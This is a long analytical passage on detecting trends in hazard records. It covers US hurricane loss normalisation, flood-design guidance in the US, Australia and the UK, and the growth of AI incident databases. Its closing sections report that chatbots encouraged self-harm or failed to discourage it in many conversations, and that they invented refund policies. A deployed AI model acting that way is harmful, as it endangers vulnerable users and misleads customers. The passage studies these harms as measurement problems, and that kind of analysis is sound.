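Counts treat a flooded village and a flooded city alike. Losses in money measure severity better, but they also grow as people build more in the path of storms. Loss normalisation estimates what a past storm would cost if it struck today. Roger Pielke and Christopher Landsea introduced the usual formula for US hurricanes in 1998:

normalised loss = original loss × inflation × growth in real wealth per person × growth in local population

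Each factor is the ratio of today's value to the value in the year of the storm. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Muller, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of Hurricane Alicia, which cost Texas $3 billion in 1983. By 2022, prices had risen by a factor of 2.48, real wealth per person by 2.07, and the population of the two affected counties by 1.87. The normalised loss is 3 × 2.48 × 2.07 × 1.87, or about $28.8 billion. A variant that uses housing units instead of population gives almost the same answer for Alicia.

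Weinkle et al. (2018), a group that included Pielke and Landsea, applied both versions to 197 hurricanes from 1900 to 2017. Normalised losses totalled about $2 trillion and showed no significant trend, which is consistent with the storm data. *Continental U.S. Hurricane Landfall Frequency and Associated Damage* (Klotzbach, Bowen and colleagues, 2018) found no significant trend since 1900 in the frequency or intensity of hurricanes striking the US mainland, although losses adjusted only for inflation had risen significantly.

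Grinsted et al. (2019), in *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900−2018*, did find a rising trend, which they attributed to a change in extreme storms caused by global warming. They expressed each loss as an equivalent area of complete destruction. For example, a $10 billion loss in a region with $50 million of wealth per square kilometre equals 200 square kilometres.

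Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock, in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, added up normalised losses in five-year blocks and found growth of 1.06 per cent a year, which compounds to a factor of about 3.6 over the whole period. They attributed this growth substantially but not entirely to climate change.

Part of the disagreement is about the original losses. Willoughby and colleagues objected that Weinkle et al. had assigned typical values to 39 storms with no recorded damage, nearly all before 1970. These values total about $33 billion, less than 2 per cent of all normalised losses, so they can hardly hide a trend in total damage. The objection about recent storms is more serious. Weinkle et al. used $82 billion for Katrina, $60 billion for Harvey and $35 billion for Irma, while the National Hurricane Center's best estimates are $125 billion, $125 billion and $50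 billion. The Center's estimates total $123 billion more, and all three storms came near the end of the record.

Weinkle et al. avoided the newer official method because it was inconsistent with how the government had estimated earlier losses. That concern is reasonable, since recent estimates probably include flood damage more completely. If analysts combine fuller estimates for recent storms with narrower ones for early storms, improved accounting will look like worsening storms. But low figures for recent storms could hide a real increase. The dispute is again about the reporting rate, which here means the share of a storm's damage that gets counted.

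The choice of which counties to count as affected by a storm can matter just as much. Weinkle et al. put the 1900 Galveston hurricane at $139 billion. Muller and colleagues used the same formula but counted only the two coastal counties within reach of its strongest winds, and put it at $58 billion. A few such storms dominate the total, and the 1926 Miami hurricane alone accounts for 12 per cent of the losses in Weinkle et al. Muller and colleagues declined to fit any trend because the sources of the damage estimates changed over time. That seems the right decision when the estimated loss from one storm can differ by more than half between studies.

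### Whether better protection hides a rising hazard

Dividing losses by exposure does not correct for changes in vulnerability, the share of exposed property that a storm of a given strength destroys. The standard formula assumes that a house in 1926 was as easy to damage as one today. If hazard rose by 0.5 per cent a year for 118 years while vulnerability fell at the same rate, hazard would grow by 80 per cent and normalised losses would stay flat.

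There is evidence that buildings and defences have improved in places. Muller and colleagues think it likely that houses rebuilt to stronger codes after Hurricane Charley in 2004 reduced the losses from Ian in 2022. The insurer Swiss Re estimated that a repeat of Katrina in 2020 would cost about $175 billion with New Orleans's new flood defences, compared with a normalised loss of $234 billion in 2022, though some of the gap is due to the second figure's later date and higher prices. Poor maintenance can increase losses.

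Weinkle et al. answered that sturdier housing would make normalised losses fall relative to the number and strength of storms striking land. They found no such divergence and concluded that any biases probably cancelled out. The logic is sound because wind and pressure measurements don't depend on how well people build. But the check is too imprecise to exclude a moderate change. Major hurricanes cause more than 80 per cent of the damage, and only about 68 struck the US mainland in 118 years. If they arrived independently, their number would have to rise from about 26 in the first half of the period to 42 in the second for the difference to be statistically significant. The check could easily miss a smaller rise if better buildings offset its effect on losses. Weinkle et al. themselves say that researchers should study climate trends with climate data instead of normalised losses.

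To separate the effects of protection from those of climate, researchers must estimate each one directly. River floods in Europe are a promising case because the records are long. Delforge and colleagues cite HANZE, a database of European flood impacts from 1870 to 2020. Researchers can simulate a flood under today's conditions, then repeat the simulation with one factor returned to its past value.

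Suppose a flood causes €900 million of damage today. It would have caused €300 million if only the buildings were those of 1950, €1,800 million if only the defences were, and €750 million if only the climate were. Growth in exposure has therefore tripled the loss, better protection has halved it, and climate change has added 20 per cent. If these effects multiply, the same event in 1950 would have cost €500 million. Adjusting that loss to today's exposure gives €1,500 million, so normalised losses appear to have fallen by 40 per cent even though climate change made the flood worse.

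The simulation needs old maps of buildings, a model of river flow checked against gauges, and a history of flood defences, which may be the hardest part to reconstruct. An analyst who infers the defences from the decline in losses cannot then use the simulation to test whether protection reduced losses, because that inference already assumes it did.

### What each correction requires

Correcting for exposure requires a denominator measured consistently over time and in the places the hazard affects. Hurricane losses divided by national GDP still reflect much of the growth in coastal building, because Florida's population grew about 41-fold between 1900 and 2020 while the whole country's grew only 4.3-fold. Vecchi and Knutson used ship reports to estimate a different kind of denominator, the amount of observation in each year.

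Where no denominator exists, analysts can use a part of the record that was complete from the start, such as hurricanes striking a well-populated coast. They need outside evidence that this part was complete, and severity ratings that meant the same thing throughout, unlike the early F2 ratings. This approach leaves fewer events, which makes the tail harder to estimate.

Analysts who can measure the hazard independently do not have to reconstruct how people reported events. In the opening example, if a census confirmed that the number of towns had quadrupled, but the analyst knew only that the reporting rate had at least doubled and at most tripled, the tenfold rise in recorded events would be compatible with anything from a 17 per cent fall in hazard to a 25 per cent rise. River gauges in a sample of the towns could narrow that range.

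## Engineering standards and agency guidance since 2008

Most engineers follow national guidelines instead of choosing between a stationary and a non-stationary model themselves. Building codes and funding rules often make these guidelines compulsory, so they show which methods agencies have been willing to put into everyday use. In the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, most guidelines still start from a stationary estimate and usually allow for climate change by applying a multiplier or adding a margin. No standard method in these countries projects a trend fitted to one river's flood record into the future.

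| Guidance | Estimate from past records | Treatment of future change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US river floods (Bulletin 17C) | Stationary | No procedure | In use |
| US rainfall (NOAA Atlas 14) | Stationary | None | In use until Atlas 15 replaces it |
| US rainfall (NOAA Atlas 15) | Varies with global temperature | Factors from climate models | In preparation |
| Australian rainfall | Stationary | 8 to 15 per cent per degree | In use |
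| UK river floods | Usually stationary | Percentage for each area and period | In use |

### River floods in the United States

US federal agencies agreed on a uniform method of flood-frequency analysis in 1967 to avoid publishing conflicting estimates for the same river. USGS published the current version, Bulletin 17C, in 2018. Analysts take the base-10 logarithms of the annual peak flows and calculate their mean m, standard deviation s and skew. The peak flow with a given annual exceedance probability is then 10^(m + K × s), where K depends on the probability and the skew.

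The skew has much the same role as the shape parameter of a GEV distribution. If m is 2 and s is 0.2, the 1 per cent flood is 246 m³/s with a skew of −0.5 and 344 m³/s with a skew of 0.5. A skew estimated from forty years of peaks has a standard error of about 0.4, so analysts average it with a regional value. Bulletin 17C also gives procedures for including floods that occurred before the gauge existed.

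Bulletin 17C normally holds all three parameters constant over time. It permits time-varying parameters where scientific evidence is good enough to quantify the effect of climate change, but it has no procedure for estimating them. *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding* (Luxford and Faulkner, 2020) quotes an explanation from the work group that wrote the bulletin. The group had not evaluated methods for handling trends over several decades, and it called adjusting records with such trends "an unresolved problem". It advised analysts who find a trend to look for its physical mechanism.

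Later evidence partly supports this choice. In tests by Luke and colleagues, stationary forecasts did best overall, but not on rivers that people had physically altered. A stationary default is therefore reasonable for most rivers, but risky where suburbs have recently been built in the basin.

Other American agencies have mostly gone no further than detecting change. The US Army Corps of Engineers built a web tool that searches flow records for trends and breaks, but Luxford and Faulkner found no Corps guidance on what to do when it finds one. A manager at San Francisco's water utility told an interviewer that stationarity was dead, yet none of the case studies from the utility's climate alliance accounted for non-stationarity directly.

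### NOAA Atlas 15

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes the rainfall depths that American engineers use to size drains and culverts. The current standard, Atlas 14, assumes stationarity, and in 2022 NOAA received federal money to replace it. NOAA plans to publish the replacement, Atlas 15, in two volumes, one with present-day estimates that account for past trends and one with projections to 2100.

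Perica, Hanrahan and colleagues (2025), in *NOAA Atlas 15 Pilot Technical Report*, describe a trial version for Montana. They fitted a GEV distribution with

μ = a₁ × M × (1 + a₂ × T)

σ = b₁ × M × (1 + b₂ × T)

Here M is the average annual maximum at the station, and T is the 30-year average of global temperature relative to 1851–1900. The shape does not vary with temperature, because a few outliers could otherwise make it change implausibly. The fit for each station also uses data from others within 160 km, with less weight on those that are farther away, at a different elevation or behind a mountain ridge.

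Separate coefficients for location and scale allow rare storms to change at a different rate from common ones. Suppose a gauge had a location of 50 mm, a scale of 15 mm and a shape of 0.1 before industrialisation, with a₂ = 0.03 and b₂ = 0.10. By 2023, when T was about 1.1 °C, the 2-year rainfall would have risen by 4 per cent and the 100-year rainfall by 8 per cent.

Perica and colleagues compared this model with a stationary version, which leaves temperature out, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The non-stationary model generally scored better where the estimated changes were largest, and the stationary model where there was little change. For the 1 per cent rainfall, the new estimates were mostly within about 20 per cent of those in Atlas 14.

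*NOAA Atlas 15 Overview* (Smith, 2025), a NOAA presentation, calls the new estimates more reliable. The Montana comparison cannot show this, because it measures how well each model fits the data used to estimate it. The estimated 100-year rainfall has also fallen in parts of the state, which may reflect a real local change or the model fitting noise.

Atlas 15 does not extend its fitted trend into the future, which is the riskiest way to use one. Volume 1 uses the trend only to bring the estimate up to 2023, much like the "updated stationary" forecast that Luke and colleagues recommended for altered rivers. For later dates, Volume 2 multiplies the Volume 1 estimate by a factor from climate models. In the trial, the factor for daily rain came from 16 global models, each combined with two methods of adding local detail. Perica and colleagues smoothed the factor over a few hundred kilometres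 because they did not trust the finer detail.

The trial offered the future estimates in two forms, by decade under an emissions scenario and by level of global warming. Indexing by warming assumes that heavy rain at 3 °C is the same whether the world gets there early or late. Combining the models' results usefully depends on that assumption, because under very high emissions the models reach 3 °C anywhere between 2040 and 2078. In 2060 their warming ranges from a little over 2 °C to over 4 °C. If rain increased by 7 per cent per degree from today's 1.1 °C, this spread alone would put heavy rain in 2060 anywhere from about 1.06 to 1.22 times today's. At 3 °C it would be 1.14 times today's, whenever that warming arrived. An engineer using the warming index still faces the uncertainty about timing when deciding which level of warming to design for.

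Politics has delayed Atlas 15. The Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of Volume 2 in spring 2025, which put the projections on hold. In June, Smith's slides described a full release with only one volume. Cassels's *Back on track* (2025) reported that a NOAA contractor ended North Carolina State University's part of the project on 10 July, then restarted it less than two weeks later. Supporters had lobbied for the project, and a flash flood in Texas on 4 July that killed at least 135 people had strengthened their case. The Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM) reported in *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* that NOAA had confirmed both volumes. In October, Minnesota DNR's *Towards Updated Precipitation Frequency Estimates* (2025) listed both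 again.

NOAA originally planned to release Volume 1 in autumn 2025. In May 2026, NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) gave September 2026 as the expected date for preliminary estimates covering the lower 48 states. A 60-day public review must precede final publication, and Atlas 14 remains the national standard until then.

NOAA has kept updating Atlas 14, with a new volume for six eastern states and Washington, D.C. While checking the data, staff found a record that listed 11.10 inches of rain from Hurricane Floyd in 1999 as 1.10 inches. Correcting such an error can change a station's 100-year estimate more than several decades of warming would.

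### The Federal Flood Risk Management Standard

The United States has also tried to allow for change without altering the flood estimates, by requiring people to build higher. In January 2015 President Obama created the Federal Flood Risk Management Standard for federally funded projects. Agencies could choose among three ways of setting the elevation:

- use the best available climate science to estimate future flood levels;
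- add 2 feet to the level of the 1 per cent flood, or 3 feet for critical buildings such as hospitals;
- build to the level of the 0.2 per cent flood.

Only the first requires a projection. The 2-foot margin is the easiest to apply, but it gives unequal protection. On a wide flood plain, the 0.2 per cent flood may be only 1 foot higher than the 1 per cent flood, so a building with the margin would stay dry in both. In a narrow valley the difference may be 5 feet, and a building with the same margin would flood in the 0.2 per cent event.

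President Trump revoked the standard in August 2017. President Biden restored it in May 2021, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought its full rule into effect in September 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and FEMA announced in March that it had stopped applying the standard, having used the full rule for little more than six months. The revocations were political decisions about federal requirements, so they are little evidence of whether the margins were the right size. They do show that a safety margin set by executive order can last for much less time than the buildings it was meant to protect.

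### Australia's rate per degree

Australia's national guideline, *Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, has had a new climate change chapter since August 2024. Engineers take the published design rainfall and apply the formula

future rainfall = design rainfall × (1 + r)^ΔT

where r is the rate per degree and ΔT is global warming since 1961–1990. The rates come from the review by Wasko and colleagues. Storms that last between 1 and 24 hours have intermediate rates.

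| Duration of rain | Rate per degree | Factor for 3 degrees | Factor across the likely range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour or less | 15% | 1.52 | 1.23–2.10 |
| 24 hours or more | 8% | 1.26 | 1.06–1.52 |

The previous edition's rate of 5 per cent per degree would have given a factor of 1.16 for 3 degrees at every duration. The new chapter most affects city drains and small catchments, which flood in short, intense storms.

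The formula also changes designs for today's climate. The world is already about a degree warmer than in 1961–1990, so an engineer sizing a drain for present conditions has to add about 15 per cent to the published rainfall for a one-hour storm.

The factor applies to rain, so the engineer still has to work out how much rain reaches the river. In the earlier example, the ground absorbs 40 mm of a 100 mm storm, leaving 60 mm of runoff. If that storm lasts a day, it brings 126 mm after 3 degrees of warming. Runoff then rises by 43 per cent, to 86 mm, if the ground still absorbs 40 mm, but by 27 per cent, to 76 mm, if drier soil absorbs 50 mm. The chapter therefore also has factors for the rain that soils absorb.

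Australian engineers rarely fit non-stationary models to the floods themselves. The 2019 edition suggested considering such models in some cases, but one of its main authors told Luxford and Faulkner that he expected the suggestion to lead few practitioners, if any, to use them. If land use has changed, engineers usually discard or adjust the old data, which Koutsoyiannis and Montanari call "stationarizing".

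### The United Kingdom's review, interim method and allowances

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, commissioned a systematic review before changing its methods. Faulkner, Luxford and Sharkey (2020) screened 9,749 articles for *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* and kept 144 that were relevant and robust enough. Most of these found that rainfall and river floods were increasing. Some of the studies that found no increase used records several centuries long, in which flood-rich and flood-poor periods alternate. Faulkner and colleagues warned that in some places a real change might stay undetectable for many decades.

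They found little evidence on how much assuming stationarity changes the results of a flood-risk analysis. This gap is serious because agencies need to know whether a more complicated method would change what they build. A river can have a statistically significant trend that shifts the estimate of its 100-year flood by less than the estimate's sampling error.

A separate project produced interim guidance and software for non-stationary flood estimates in March 2020. It went further than Bulletin 17C by giving British engineers an official tool for fitting such models, but the tool works on only one gauged river at a time. Luxford and Faulkner recommended developing better ways to find the causes of trends and a method for ungauged rivers that would also reduce the uncertainty of single-site estimates.

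British engineers use percentage allowances for future floods. The Environment Agency once had a single figure of 20 per cent, but since 2021 its allowances for England have varied by group of river catchments and by period (the 2020s, 2050s and 2080s). There are three allowances for each group and period, central (the 50th percentile of the projections), higher central (the 70th) and upper end (the 95th). Engineers use the central allowance for most housing and the higher central one for essential infrastructure.

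Using the interim method together with the allowances can count the same increase twice. Suppose floods on a river will be 30 per cent larger in the 2080s than in the late twentieth century, and 10 percentage points of that increase have already happened. An engineer who fits a trend to bring the estimate up to date, then adds the full 30 per cent, gets an increase of 43 per cent (1.1 × 1.3). The correct further increase is about 18 per cent (1.3/1.1). For this reason, Luxford and Faulkner wanted models of past and future change to be part of one method. Atlas 15 would have the same problem if its factors did not start from the date of the Volume 1 estimates.

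### Why agencies prefer a factor

One reason is consistency. The drifting river in the previous sections rises by 1 m³/s a year, and the slope estimated from a 30-year record has a standard error of 0.95. If two similar rivers have the same true trend and independent floods, their fitted slopes will typically differ by about 1.3 m³/s a year. Over 50 years, that difference grows to 67 m³/s. The agency would then have to explain why one town must build a much higher wall than its neighbour because of chance.

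Many rivers have no gauge, so engineers estimate their floods from rainfall, catchment size and data from similar rivers. They can multiply these estimates by a factor such as 1.3, but they cannot fit a trend without a record. Factors also let agencies keep their existing tables. For example, USGS's *Development of Projected Depth-Duration-Frequency Curves* (2025) provides factors for 242 Atlas 14 stations in Florida.

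Liability probably matters too. An engineer who applies the official factor can point to the guideline, while one who fits a trend has to defend the choice of covariate, formula and starting year, any of which can change the answer. Publishing estimates for several levels of warming moves some of this responsibility back to the people who write local codes. NOAA asks reviewers of Atlas 15 which levels they intend to use, from 1.5 to 5 °C, and a city that adopts Volume 2 will have to pick one.

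Canada's federal procedures suggest that applying a reasonable but conservative factor to a stationary estimate may be more cost-effective than a non-stationary analysis. A Canadian research network that had published many papers on non-stationary methods told Luxford and Faulkner that the methods were not mature enough for its national flood procedures.

Sea level is the main exception, partly because agencies do not have to estimate its effect from rare floods. Agencies in all three countries let mean sea level rise in their calculations, although they usually keep storm surges and tides stationary. In a GEV model, the location parameter then rises by one metre for each metre of mean sea level rise, because a surge of a given size starts from higher water. However, Faulkner and colleagues found that tides change as the sea rises, which makes the assumption of stationary tides less accurate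 for larger rises.

### Problems with a fixed factor

The same percentage allowance can give rivers different levels of protection. Two of the rivers in the first section have the same location and scale parameters but shape parameters of 0.1 and −0.1. Adding 20 per cent to the 100-year flood produces a flood with a present return period of 300 years on the first river and 1,200 years on the second. If floods of every size grow by 20 per cent, walls designed for these larger floods will provide 100-year protection on both rivers, as intended. If floods grow by only 10 per cent, the second river will still have a much larger margin than the first.

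Engineers who apply a common factor also assume that rare and ordinary floods change by the same proportion. In Australian rivers, however, ordinary floods have tended to shrink while rarer ones have become more frequent. Applying the factor to rainfall and then modelling the soil can reproduce some of this pattern, but applying it directly to floods cannot.

Applying the factor also scales any error in the original estimate. If the climate has changed during the record, a stationary estimate describes an average of past conditions, and a factor that starts from today leaves out the change so far. Perica and colleagues quote a warning from a 2024 US National Academies report that neglecting climate change generally underestimates present as well as future risk. Volume 1 of Atlas 15 is meant to correct this, though doing so requires estimating a local trend.

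More broadly, Luxford and Faulkner criticise agencies for concentrating on the size of each year's largest peak. They recommended studying all floods, including how often they occur, how long they last, how much water they carry and whether they cluster. A reservoir that can absorb one large flood may fail if two arrive in a month, and raising the peak by 20 per cent does not test for that.

The agencies chose their factors partly because they are simple and uniform, so their preference is weak evidence that the factors are accurate. Checking the factors against later storms will take a long time. After another half a degree of warming, rainfall estimates based on Australia's rates of 8 and 15 per cent per degree would differ by only about 3 per cent, far less than the largest storm of the year ordinarily varies from one year to the next.

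## AI incident records and what they show about trends

AI incident databases are only a few years old, and they resemble early disaster records in that a rising count may reflect more hazard, more use of AI or better reporting. The AI Incident Database, an open repository launched in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People submit news stories and other reports, editors check whether AI played a large enough part, and multiple reports of one event count as a single incident. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports.

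The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. The count rose by 56 per cent in 2024, from 149 to 233, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index. *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 362 for 2025, a further rise of 55 per cent. It adds that the database favours English-language media and prominent events, and that editors keep revising the totals for past years.

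The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It takes AI-related events from a service that groups more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated news. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, because later articles would probably become separate events. The OECD switched to this method in November 2024 and has been reprocessing older entries, so a jump in recorded incidents around that date could be due to the change in method.

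The OECD monitor averaged 326 incidents a month in the half-year to January 2026, while the AI Incident Database averaged 30 a month in 2025. Both records are rising, but the monitor's figure is about ten times higher, partly because they count different things. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched both for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but these covered only one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The rest were duplicates or general stories about the problem. In the AI Incident Database, the 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries that described large numbers of users or chatbot personas.

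The mix of incidents has changed too. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that malicious uses of AI, such as scams, have grown eightfold in the database since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. According to an MIT tracker that classifies the database's incidents, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of them. A model fitted to the total number of incidents therefore describes mostly different technologies at the start and end of the record.

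The rising counts alone can't show that deployment is outpacing safety assurance, though *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats them as a sign that it is. An editor of the database told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, found that incidents had stayed a stable share of all AI-related news events. Like the adjustment for tornado outbreaks, using this share corrects for growing media attention but can hide a real increase in harm.

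### A forecast from the calendar alone

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) mentions extrapolating past trends as one use of incident data. A hackathon team did this in November 2025 with a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of independent events. In their model, the logarithm of the expected annual total follows a curve in time that can change direction in 2021, and the fit gives recent years more weight. Calendar year is the only covariate for the total.

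The team tested the model by forecasting each year from 2022 to 2024 from the years before it. The forecasts were 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the recorded totals were 98, 149 and 215. The team's version of the data had 215 incidents for 2024 instead of 233. The average error was 10.6 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for a simple baseline that scaled up the average of the last three years. But the baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. Placing the break in 2021 may also have helped the model, since a forecaster at the end of 2022 would have had little reason to put it there.

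The tests provide little evidence about the forecast's uncertainty, because the team adjusted its 90 per cent prediction intervals until they contained all three test years. Even without that adjustment, intervals with only a 60 per cent chance of containing each outcome would contain all three 22 per cent of the time, if the outcomes were independent.

The median forecast grows by about 45 per cent a year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030. The team described this as a 6- to 11-fold rise in five years, but that compares 2030 with the 2024 total of 215. Measured from the model's 2025 figure, the rise is 4- to 8-fold. The model's forecasts have been too low so far. Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents in 2025, or about 334 if scaled down in proportion to the difference between its 2024 total and the team's.

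The forecast assumes that reporting and definitions stay the same and that the growth since 2021 continues. The team also smoothed away falls in the total, so the model could hardly have predicted a decline. The assumption about reporting conflicts with the team's own discussion, where they expect European regulation to increase recorded incidents by improving detection. The forecast might help an editor plan for future workload, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Continuing a fitted trend, as the forecast does, was also rarely the best choice in the tests on American rivers.

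### Self-driving cars as a check on news reports

AI incident databases can rarely be compared with a more complete record. California makes this possible for self-driving cars by requiring companies that test them there to report every collision within ten days and disclose how many miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with 75 self-driving incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between July 2014 and February 2025.

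The database recorded no incidents in 57 per cent of the months. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, but the fitted distribution of delays has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. Because of these delays, the database undercounts incidents in the most recent months.

The monthly counts in the two records had a correlation of 0.12, so one explains less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other. Shifting the database by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation only to 0.20. Abraham and colleagues also used each record separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. After the company Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero in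 the official record, while incidents in the database rose because the suspension attracted news coverage.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the period the mileage data cover, the cars drove 23.4 million miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was nearly flat. The rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents, but the data are too sparse to establish that. With 39 incidents split across two periods of equal mileage, the rate would have to fall by more than half from the first to the second for the difference to be significant. The mileage also covers only California, whereas some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

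Abraham and colleagues found an upward trend when they weighted incidents by severity (p = 0.078). This is weak evidence that crashes are getting worse, because the severity ratings measure national security impact. None of the 75 incidents is in the top category, not even the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Only three are in the second-highest category, including one in which a navigation app directed drivers towards wildfires.

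Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts who know the industry can determine the state of a risk from the database alone, but that statistical models cannot. As an example, they used incident reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise left. Those dates explain much of the change in exposure. However, the example is not a blind test of expert judgement, because Abraham and colleagues were also analysing the official record.

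They had no official record for deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from how many programmers had bookmarked eight open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for exposure and media attention, they found that risk rose to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The result held when they varied the model's settings. But bookmarks are a weak measure of how many deepfakes people make, and they miss commercial apps.

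### Incidents per use of AI

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. No single source provides one, so they built two indices, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. The usage index averages user numbers, messages, the amount of text and other data models process, and business spending, which counts double.

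| Measure (2023 = 1) | 2025 | Range with one series left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3.77 | 2.54–5.94 |
| Usage | 19.26 | 15.13–33.58 |
| Incidents per unit of usage | 0.196 | 0.112–0.309 |

Incidents grew by about 100 per cent a year and usage by about 350 per cent, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80 per cent in two years. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 cases. In the other case, only the companies' disclosures remained in the incident index, and the ratio rose sharply, partly because these disclosures have so little data for 2023.

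These tests show that no single series produces the result, but they cannot detect a bias that affects most of the series. If news outlets lose interest in routine AI failures, for example, the recorded share of incidents will fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown. That growth could explain the whole decline only if the recorded share had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, which seems unlikely in two years. If the share had halved, the true rate would still have fallen by about 61 per cent.

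The choice of denominator is a bigger concern. Models that reason at length before answering process far more text per question, so the amount of text processed can grow faster than the number of tasks. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 per cent. The true improvement could be larger if OpenAI got better at detecting violations over that period.

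Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual data points cannot establish a statistical trend and that the incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked. Businesses also have reasons to hide their AI failures. There is still reasonably good evidence that recorded incidents have grown more slowly than AI use, but it is much less certain how much safer each use has become.

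### When the evidence supports no trend

Mengesha and colleagues ask narrower questions and allow "unclassifiable" as an answer. For each type of harm, they estimate total harm and exposure in two periods, then put the result in one of four classes:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

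They abstain if experts cannot agree on a plausible range, if the range spans more than a factor of 100, or if the two trends are too uncertain to tell apart.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is the number of conversations in which US users raise suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all major chatbots and estimated that there were about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that. The estimated number of these harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025.

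Harm therefore grew more slowly (1.7-fold) than exposure (3-fold), so the class is "mitigating" even though total harm increased. In a simulation with rough error ranges, Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 per cent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 per cent and "escalating" 9.8 per cent.

The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's data. The improvement comes entirely from the company's lower failure rates after July 2025, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every chatbot. OpenAI measured these rates on deliberately challenging conversations, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. The direction of the trend is more reliable if ordinary conversations improved as much as the challenging ones and other companies made similar progress.

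Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable because attackers don't report how often they try and failed attacks leave few public records, so there is no good count of attempts to use as a denominator. Malicious use is also the fastest-growing category in the AI Incident Database, so exposure is hardest to measure where recorded incidents are rising most.

### Whether the worst losses are growing

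AI could become safer per use while its worst failures become more damaging. Trout and colleagues think the upper limit of severity is rising. They point out that chatbots were inventing refund policies in 2022 and were the subject of wrongful death suits by 2025. But the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the chance that any one incident is severe stays the same.

If losses are independent and the chance of one exceeding x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ) for large x, then the expected number of losses above x among n incidents is proportional to n × x^(−1/ξ). The typical largest loss therefore grows in proportion to n^ξ, just as the largest event grows with the length of a design life. The table applies this to a 3.8-fold increase in incidents, the growth in Trout and colleagues' index, with the severity distribution unchanged.

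| Shape ξ | Growth in the typical largest loss | Chance that the later year's largest loss is at least ten times the earlier one's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4-fold | less than 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9-fold | 4% |
| 1 | 3.8-fold | 28% |

With a shape parameter of 0.5, the largest loss roughly doubles. Whatever the shape, the later year has a 79 per cent chance (3.8/4.8) of containing the larger of the two years' worst losses, because it has 3.8 times as many incidents. A new record is therefore almost no evidence that severity has changed, and even a tenfold jump is weak evidence if the tail is heavy enough.

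This explanation holds only if the number of actual incidents has grown. If people had just started reporting more small incidents, the count would have risen but the largest loss would have stayed about the same. The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, but Trout and colleagues note that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. One fault could therefore harm many customers at once, and the total loss from it could grow with the number of users even if the loss per user did not.

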